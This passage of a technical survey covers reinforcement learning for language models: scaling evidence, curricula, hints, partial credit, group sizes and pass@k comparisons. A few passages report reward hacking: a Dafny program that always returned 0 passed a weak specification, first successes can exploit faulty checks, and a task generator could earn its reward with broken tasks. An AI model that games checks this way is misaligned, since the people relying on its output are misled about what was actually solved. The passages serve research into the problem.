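where $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase in parameter space. This is the same direction that reinforcement learning follows to raise the hit rate. Both methods learn from the verdict, and the number of tokens in the loss makes no difference. Reinforcement learning probably does better because it also uses failures, which reduces noise, and because it keeps generating fresh rollouts instead of training repeatedly on old ones.

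Whether reinforcement learning is fast also depends on the unit of measurement. Models sometimes improve noticeably within ten training steps, which almost never happens in pretraining, but each step can be very large. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per step, with 16 rollouts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per rollout. Ten such steps contain 81,920 rollouts and up to 1.3 billion tokens.

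Defenders of the method concede that reinforcement learning works this well only when the starting model can already almost do the task. A few bits can't teach a model a language from scratch. Older game-playing systems that learned everything through rewards needed enormous amounts of practice for games that people learn in minutes. So developers often add mid-training, a stage of training on examples that resemble the target task, before reinforcement learning. This raises the share of attempts that succeed and leaves fewer bits to learn from rewards.

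A model that is only a few bits away from a solution may also need many attempts to find it. The defence explains why the model learns so much from each success, but successes are still rare.

### From information to progress

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord makes a separate argument based on measured performance. He compares training OpenAI's o1 for longer using reinforcement learning with letting it think for longer when answering a question, which uses more inference compute. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

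Ord concludes that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times more compute. The rounded figures from the o1 chart give a factor closer to 4,000. But a later chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which fits his estimate better.

He then compares this with pretraining. Earlier studies suggest that using 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. By his rule, matching that improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The estimate has several weaknesses, including that one of those studies used board games and that his rule comes mostly from a single benchmark.

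Until recently, this poor rate of return cost developers little because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase that takes the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining adds only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in ability before cheap scaling ended.

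Ord wrote that these results fit with the shortage of information in reinforcement learning, but the connection is weaker than it looks. Suppose that performance under pretraining is $a + b\log C$, where $C$ is compute. If another method gets only $1/k$ as much information from each unit of compute, its performance is

$$a+b\log\frac{C}{k} = (a-b\log k)+b\log C.$$

The handicap lowers the curve but leaves its slope at $b$. Even with $k = 10{,}000$, each tenfold increase in compute would bring the same improvement as it would without the handicap. Ord's charts show a difference in slope, which a constant handicap can't explain. After critics pointed this out, Ord agreed that the information argument doesn't have quite the right form to explain the results.

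The slope does become flatter if each unit of compute yields less and less information as training goes on. This can happen because rollouts get longer. R1-Zero's grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or by roughly one token per step. If length keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps $n$, total compute grows as $n^2$, and

$$\log n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C.$$

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. That could explain much of the difference Ord observed, but not all of his million-fold estimate.

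Each rollout can also provide less information as the model's accuracy rises and teams reuse the same problems. Teams can counter these effects by limiting rollout length and adding new, harder problems. They had little reason to while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference compute often brings a better return than more reinforcement learning, but challenges Ord's conclusions in two ways. First, even if better performance requires longer answers, the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell less than the token count, by about threefold,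 because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

Second, the 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers. Ord later found a version with relative values, which confirmed that the o1 chart covered a hundredfold range. The larger objection still stands, because a better training method can change the slope.

### Measured scaling

Khatri and colleagues give the best evidence for that objection. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip) to compare reinforcement learning recipes, mainly on mathematics problems. They describe the share of problems solved after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

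$$R(C) = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. With their best recipe, called ScaleRL, $B$ was about 2, so reaching 90% of the possible gain takes about nine times as much compute as reaching 10%. Replacing only its loss function with the one from *DAPO* lowered $B$ to 1.77, which raises that ratio to about twelve.

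These multiples aren't directly comparable with Ord's because the tasks, models and ranges of scores differ, but they show that the return depends heavily on the method. The ceiling can also change. In an earlier version of the recipe, calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Khatri and colleagues also found that allowing longer rollouts slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

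The curves can also predict results. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance up to 100,000. They measured performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the error rate on new mathematics problems fell as a power of training compute in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results from the smaller models predicted how quickly the largest would learn. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but this advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm, which suggests that a model can keep learning from verdicts on fresh rollouts even when it has seen the problems before.

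A curve that fits well over a short range may still be the wrong one to extend. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two often fitted almost equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. If a doubling is enough to separate the two curves, a straight line from the o1 charts is a poor guide to the effect of a million times more compute.

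The apparent slope also depends on what researchers measure. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch in two simple video games. Average game scores were hard to predict, so they compared agents on the same levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times larger. But they argue that no such law will hold in every environment.

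Developers ultimately care about whether the improvement is worth the price. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, puts the cost of their reinforcement learning at $2.6 million and $0.9 million, and shows that spending more improved results on a software engineering benchmark. A method that extracts very little information per token can still be worth that price.

Some evidence supports Ord's guess that reinforcement learning makes models better at narrow tasks without making them better in general. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved models' programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training often had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma models in other subjects. But a lack of information may not be the reason. When they instead trained Gemma on 40,000 worked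 mathematics solutions, which contain far more information per token, its performance fell in every area they tested outside mathematics.

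## Raising the hit rate and spending attempts well

Raising the hit rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts the average number of attempts per success from 10,000 to 100. Dividing the same rollouts differently among problems rarely reduces that number nearly as much. A team with hard problems should therefore work on the hit rate first, starting with the model itself.

### Starting from a better model

More mid-training can produce a better starting model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports that adding more mid-training data at the end of pretraining improved accuracy and pass@k on reasoning puzzles.

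The pretraining data doesn't have to cover the hardest problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems a model saw in pretraining, measuring difficulty by the number of operations required. When the model had seen a limited number of problems with 7 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised its pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points. When it had seen more of them, the final model was better still, but less of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

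*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. On harder problems, the mix of pretraining data affected the results more than model size did, so adding relevant data may be a better use of money than switching to a larger model.

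Training on the wrong material can make a model worse. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. When retested, the model had a hit rate of 0.6% on them, which fits the earlier point that 128 failures can't rule out a hit rate of up to 2.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised the rate to 13.6%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on complete human solutions, the rate reached only 2.0%, and the model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 48% to 34%.

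They attribute this to the large difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. Long fine-tuning makes the model memorise the human solutions, which leaves little variety for reinforcement learning to select from. Stopping fine-tuning early produces a model that can't write reliably in either style. Fine-tuning on the opening of a human solution followed by the model's own successful ending did less damage, with a hit rate of 5.1%. This fits what Singh and colleagues found earlier, that a model's own correct solutions made better training data than human ones.

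### Choosing problems by their current hit rate

A group of rollouts is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the hit rate is one half. Hit rates change during training, so the best problems to train on change too. An autocurriculum uses the model's own results to keep updating which problems it trains on.

Rajaraman and colleagues show where the saving comes from by comparing two learners with an exact verifier. The learner without a curriculum collects correct rollouts on every training problem. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, it needs about $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$ problems, where $\Pi$ is the class of models that training could produce. Finding a correct rollout takes up to about $C$ attempts per problem, so the total is roughly

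$$\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}.$$

The learner with an autocurriculum works in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with three steps:

1. The models trained so far answer new problems, the verifier checks the answers, and the learner gives more weight to the problems they get wrong.
2. The learner samples about $C$ rollouts from the starting model on each selected problem and trains a new model on the correct ones. The new model only has to solve about three-quarters of the problems in that round.
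3. The new model joins the earlier ones, and they answer future problems by vote.

Reaching 75% accuracy takes about $\log|\Pi|$ problems however small $\varepsilon$ is. The expensive sampling therefore happens on far fewer problems, and the total falls to roughly

$$C\log|\Pi|\log(1/\varepsilon)+\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term comes from answering many problems to find the ones that the models still get wrong. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and leaving out the shared factor $\log|\Pi|$, the total falls from 1,000,000 rollouts to about 46,000, roughly 20 times fewer, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. (The earlier figure of 10,100 also left out the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.) With a target error of 10%, the reduction is only about fourfold.

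Almost all of the 46,000 rollouts are needed to get started, and the curriculum can't remove that requirement. The proof also assumes that each problem has one correct answer and that the starting model solves each one with probability at least $1/C$. The method abandons any problem that falls below that probability.

A badly chosen mix of easy and hard problems can stop a model from learning the hard ones. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on the hard set alone, its hit rate on those problems reached 13.6%. It reached only 8.2% when they added 256 easier problems, and 2.2% when they added 1,000. With the 1,000 added problems, the AIME score rose from 50% to 62%, so a team that looked only at that benchmark would have missed the lower hit rate on hard problems.

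They attribute this to ray interference, in which the problems that already earn rewards dominate the updates to the parameters that all the problems share. In a small experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, the easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one when the two were unrelated. An equally easy problem that was closely related to the hard one slowed it much less.

Removing the easier problems altogether also has a drawback. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on problems it had failed 128 times, and it became much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the set with moderately easy problems largely prevented this but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones. Very easy problems didn't help. The loss on hard problems was much smaller than in Qu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model, so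 each team has to measure this loss for its own mix.

### Building long problems from short ones

Some problems have low hit rates mainly because they are long. Suppose a model has to keep a running total through 100 operations and gets each operation right 90% of the time. Its chance of reaching the correct total is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. On a stretch of ten operations, it succeeds about one time in three. If training on such stretches raises its success rate on them to 99%, the model can do ten in a row about 90% of the time, and the training never required a one-in-38,000 success.

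*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for semiautomata. A semiautomaton holds a state, such as a running total, and updates it by the same rule each time it reads a new input. The method breaks long problems into short blocks, learns to solve the blocks, and combines the solutions, so the starting model needs adequate coverage only of the short blocks. In the running-total example, the coverage coefficient $C$ falls from about 38,000 to about 3.

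The proof requires a fixed, deterministic rule, and the state at the end of one block must contain everything the next block needs. A running total meets these conditions, but a long mathematical proof may not, because a late step can depend on any earlier one and it may be unclear where to split the steps into blocks. The state can be a whole block of text, which makes the second condition easier to meet. A team would also need some way to check the short problems.

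The evidence from language models is mixed. GPT-J learned to add long numbers by first getting good at shorter ones, and the 22-point gain described above came on problems about twice as long as those in pretraining. But *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* found that, before reinforcement learning, models that had learned individual reasoning patterns still had difficulty combining them in new ways. Qu and colleagues' experiments suggest that easier problems in the same subject are not enough, so the short problems have to be actual parts of the long one.

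### Starting from a hint or part of a solution

If someone has already solved a problem, the model can begin with part of that solution. Qu and colleagues cut each human solution at several evenly spaced points and chose the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of prompts with and without the opening. The model wrote everything after the opening itself, and training never rewarded it for reproducing the human text.

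This table gives average hit rates with no hints in the test. HMMT is another mathematics competition, harder than the AIME.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems, with hints | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

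When the model trained only on the hard problems, hints raised its hit rate on them slightly, although pass@16 rose from 33% to 43%. Hints helped much more when the model also trained on easier problems, which competed for the updates. These gains were measured on problems the model had trained on, so the gains on the two competitions are better evidence that it learned something general.

Qu and colleagues argue that the transfer happens because training teaches the model to finish from the promising point where the hint leaves it. Without the hint, the model then only has to reach a point close to that one. Reasoning models also often go back over earlier steps, so rollouts that begin with a hint still give them practice with the start of the problem.

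To test this explanation, they told the model to continue from the opening without restating or reworking any of it. With this instruction, the model solved more problems when given the hint but fewer without it. An instruction can therefore raise the success rate during hinted training and still make the final model worse.

*Teach to Learn* (2026) shows why hinted training can fail to transfer by writing the training objective as a sum:

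$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{no hint}}+\mathcal L_{\text{hint}}.$$

If every rollout without a hint fails, the first term provides no signal, and the model learns only from prompts it will never see in use. Keeping the original prompt in the training set lets the first term take over once the model starts to succeed without hints.

A hint can also be too strong. With groups of 16 rollouts, a hint that raises the hit rate from 0.1% to 30% raises the share of mixed groups from 1.6% to 99.7%. A hint that raises the hit rate to 99.9% leaves the share at 1.6%, because nearly every rollout succeeds.

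Several methods adjust the amount of help as the model learns. The method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when a group of attempts has no successes. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes revealing more and more of a reference solution. Once the model has the whole solution, its task changes from completing the solution to verifying it.

In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second language model, the teacher, adjusts the hints given to the model being trained, the student. The teacher regularly reads the student's rollouts, then writes strategies for whole types of task and hints for individual problems that the student can't solve. Before using a new strategy, it tests the student on separate tasks with the new strategy, the old one and none. After this training, the student's success rate without hints on the household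 tasks in ALFWorld was 7.2 percentage points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Two further runs show how easily hints can do harm. A fixed set of published strategies left the student 8.1 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the tests of new strategies lowered the score by 14.1 points, more than the method's whole advantage. In mathematics, the method beat the reported results of QuestA, which gives half of each solution as a hint, then switches to a quarter at a fixed point in training. The method needed about a third as many training steps as QuestA, though that count excludes the teacher's compute.

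A team that uses hints should therefore track the hit rate without them throughout training. If only the hinted rate rises, the model is learning to use hints. Partial solutions also require someone to have solved the problem already, so they can't help with open questions.

### Giving partial credit

Partial credit gives a near miss a higher reward than a hopeless attempt, so the model has something to learn before its first success.

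In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained finely graded rewards from general-purpose models. The verifier grades an attempt on a scale with up to 20 levels, and the reward is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the verifier gives each one. This avoids most ties. On one difficult pair of programming attempts, an ordinary five-level judge gave both the same grade in 88 of 100 evaluations. The 20-level average never tied and gave the correct attempt the higher score in 77.

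They used these scores to train a policy for a simulated robot arm. The verifier estimated the robot's progress at every step from images of each attempt, and training added this estimate to the usual reward for success. Training with the usual reward alone took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rates, and its final success rate was 69%, compared with 76% when the estimate was added.

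On MATH, the benefit was only about 1.1-fold, likely in part because Qwen3-8B already solves many of those problems, so fewer groups depend on partial credit. The step counts also exclude the verifier's compute. If the verifier uses as much compute as the rollouts, a 10% reduction in steps doesn't make up for it.

A simpler kind of partial credit rewards stages that software can check exactly. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker can prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the proof check, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

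The average reward on 265 validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the 618 training tasks had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting. The 0.1 reward for partial credit may have kept the run from failing, but Tan did not test this by repeating the training without it.

The average reward combines credit for compiling with credit for passing the proof check. An average of 0.581 means that at least 53% of programs passed the proof check, even if all the others compiled. But the starting average of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% passed, or that 22% compiled and none passed.

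Some programs also passed the check without solving the task. One task asked for the solution to a packing problem, but its formal specification required only a non-negative number, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Tan removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications, added tasks from other sources and trained again. The average reward then rose from 0.003 to 0.247 before falling to 0.097, which is low enough to have come entirely from programs that compiled but proved nothing.

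GRPO can also exaggerate small rewards. Suppose one of eight programs earns a small reward for compiling and none passes the proof check. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the program that compiled an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been a full proof. Until some rollout passes, training therefore reinforces compiling as strongly as it would reinforce a proof.

The easier stage can improve first, as it did in a later run by Tan. A 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that passed the proof check rose from 1–2% to about 10%.

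*SCOPE-RL* (2026) limits another way to collect partial credit without solving the problem, which is to guess later answers and skip the work that leads to them. It divides a problem into sub-questions and rewards a correct sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are correct too. If a model gets the first, second and fourth of four sub-questions right, it earns credit for only the first two.

### Generating tasks of the right difficulty

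A program that plays a board game against a copy of itself wins about half its games no matter how good it gets, which keeps its hit rate near one half. Language tasks have no natural opponent of equal strength, but a task generator can play a similar role if it can reliably control how difficult the tasks are.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In one puzzle, the solver must find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and the grid grows by one row and one column at each of five difficulty levels. The checker calculates the lowest total with a standard algorithm, so the model that writes the puzzle doesn't have to be able to solve it by reasoning in words.

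Each generator was tested with Claude and kept only if its higher levels were measurably harder. This removed most puzzles that Claude always or never solved. After training on 16,000 puzzles from 418 generators, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. Drawing the same number of puzzles from more generators also helped.

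However, Claude's success rate may be a poor guide to the trained model's, and a fixed set of puzzles becomes easier as the model improves. To hold the trained model's hit rate near one half, a team would have to keep measuring it at each difficulty level and raise the level when the rate gets too high.

A hit rate of one half doesn't guarantee that a task is worth learning. Predicting a fair coin has a hit rate of one half no matter how long the model trains, and so does a badly worded question with two equally reasonable answers when the checker accepts only one. A model rewarded for writing tasks that another model solves half the time could therefore earn its reward by writing ambiguous or broken tasks. A better test is whether the hit rate rises with training.

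### Moving rollouts between problems

Dropping problems whose attempts all succeed or all fail, as *DAPO* does, can discard the ones a team most wants the model to solve. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct got at least one correct answer on fewer than half of the problems in *DAPO*'s own training set, with 32 attempts at each. A team that uses the filter should return to the discarded problems as the model improves.

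Another option is to give hard problems more rollouts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of an easy question and a hard one with eight rollouts each. If none of the hard question's rollouts is correct, twelve rollouts for the hard question and four for the easy one might be better.

Whether this helps depends on how hard the question is. Adding one rollout to a group of $G$ raises its chance of being mixed by

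$$p(1-p)^G+p^G(1-p).$$

For hard problems the second term is negligible, and the first is largest at $p = 1/(G+1)$, or about 11% for a group of eight. The table gives the expected number of mixed groups from the pair when the easy question has a hit rate of 50%.

| Hit rate on the hard question | 8 and 8 rollouts | 4 easy, 12 hard |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 0.99 |
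| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

By this measure, the move barely helps at 10% and hurts at 1% and below. A team might still accept that loss if a success on the hard question is worth much more. But four extra rollouts add almost no chance of success on a question that needs a thousand.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) automates the allocation. It sorts problems into bins by difficulty and gives each bin its own number of rollouts, while keeping the overall average fixed. It gives more rollouts to the bins where they improve the update most. The calculation above suggests these will often be moderately hard problems, since extra rollouts on the hardest would have little effect.

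### Choosing the group size

The total number of rollouts in a run is

$$N = B \times G \times M,$$

where $B$ is the number of problems per step, $G$ the group size and $M$ the number of steps. With about a million rollouts and 32 problems per step, groups of 8 allow 4,096 steps, while groups of 512 allow only 64.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared such choices in experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours. Small groups learned faster at first but levelled off sooner, so the best group size rose with the compute budget, up to a point. On problems with initial hit rates of 30–60%, the best size reached 512. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, groups of 512 led to overfitting and the best size was 256.

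On problems with initial hit rates of at most about 6%, the best group size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave worse final results. Large groups used many rollouts on problems that still gave no signal. Smaller groups allowed more updates on problems the model had begun to solve.

The best group size for hard problems also depended on the goal. Larger groups increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups were better for solving a problem in all four. On problems the model had initially failed 128 times, larger groups improved coverage but lowered average accuracy.

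Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4 to 32 on mathematics and also found that small groups did better with little compute and large groups did better with more.

Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed per mixed group, so their advantage must come from something else. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger groups make progress more even across problems and so reduce interference. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that these experiments don't separate how many rollouts end up in groups with a signal from how much the model learns from each of those rollouts. The best group size may therefore change when a team filters its groups.

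### What to try at each hit rate

The table assumes groups of about 16 rollouts and a verifier accurate enough for the given hit rate. Its boundaries are rules of thumb because the evidence comes from different models and tasks.

| Hit rate without help | What to try | How to spend rollouts | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Replace with harder or newly generated problems | Occasional checks only | Accuracy falls after the problems are removed |
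| 10–90% | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Small groups on a small budget, larger ones on a large budget | Harder problems stop improving |
| 1–10% | Choose these problems more often, and add partial credit if it is reliable | Move some rollouts here from easier problems | The model improves only at the easier stages |
| 0.01–1% | Use short openings of known solutions, or train on shorter parts | Adjust the help until about half of the rollouts succeed | Only the hinted hit rate rises |
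| Below 0.01%, or no success yet | Do more mid-training, or break the problem into parts | A few test rollouts after each improvement to the model | The first successes exploit a faulty check |

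## Testing whether training added ability or only made it more reliable

If training raises a model's success rate, the model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may only be solving problems more often that it could already solve occasionally. Greater reliability is useful but limited, because once the model always solves the problems it could already solve occasionally, more of the same training gains nothing. Researchers distinguish new ability from greater reliability by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and comparing pass@k at small and large $k$.

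### The pass@k comparison

Pass@k measures reliability at $k = 1$, but at large $k$ it comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve at all. This is because even a model that solves a problem in only 0.5% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Suppose training raises the hit rate on one problem from 0.05 to 0.6 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

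| Attempts ($k$) | Before training | After training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 50.0% |
| 28 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

On a single attempt, the trained model's success rate is ten times the original's. The original model overtakes it at 28 attempts and eventually solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one answer and can't check it, but the original is better for someone with a proof checker and a budget for 1,000 attempts.

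Drawing exactly $k$ rollouts per problem would give a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of $k$ of them would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two correct rollouts out of ten, the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 70/210$, or 67%. Plugging the observed 20% hit rate into $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 59%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

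### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

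They also followed one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones for testing:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage only slightly. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points.

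The base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Switching between six reinforcement learning algorithms made little difference. Trained models write less varied answers, so Yue and colleagues also raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind the base model at large $k$. However, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the base model at every $k$.

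Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what this kind of training can achieve, and that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They have less evidence about the reasoning than about coverage. In one test, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but that test used only two AIME problems.

### Lucky guesses and token limits

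With enough attempts, a model can get a short answer right without solving the problem. Guessing uniformly at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would give it a pass@1,024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. So guessing can't explain the whole result, though a dozen AIME problems are too few to show how much it contributes on that test.

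Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO recipe, and counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the working were right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution's working several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On easier sets the two models were close, and on Minerva training brought no improvement.

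These results depend on the judge. If it accepts some flawed working, that probably helps the base model more, because the base model produces more flawed solutions. The true gap would then be larger than the measured one. But if the judge wrongly rejects more of the base model's good solutions, perhaps because they are untidy, the measured gap would be too large. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand but could not check most of them.

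*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no judge. It counts the problems on which at least a share $\tau$ of the rollouts are correct, so a few lucky guesses are no longer enough. In the example with two problems, the base model solves both at $\tau = 1\%$ and neither at $\tau = 50\%$, while the trained model solves one at either threshold. The measure helps show the threshold at which the trained model overtakes the base model, but a high threshold excludes problems the model rarely solves, even when those solutions are real and not guesses.

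Comparisons at small $k$ have a different problem, because a model can fail by running out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering within the token limit, *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished, and *reach* is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong. To allow for chance, the paper subtracts from reach the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

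With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected the problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. When the starting models already had room to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

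Eight failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After these checks, only 3.5% still appeared to be problems that only the trained model could solve. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning enabled these particular models to solve few new problems. All of them had already learned to reason at length, most had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they trained mainly on mathematics.

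### Longer training and tasks the base model can't do

Another objection is that the early comparisons used short training runs on familiar subjects, where the base model could already solve most problems given enough attempts. ProRL, a 2025 method, extends reinforcement learning to thousands of steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's results as evidence that training can expand what a model can solve on tasks it initially does badly on, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

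Longer training doesn't always have this effect. Yang found that the second version of ProRL improved on physics only by finishing within its limit of 8,000 tokens. *BroRL* (2025) reports that this version had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and that continuing with 16 rollouts per problem eventually made it worse. With 512 rollouts per problem, it kept improving, but slowly. Its mathematics score rose from 62.6 to 63.0 over 84 steps that used almost nine million rollouts.

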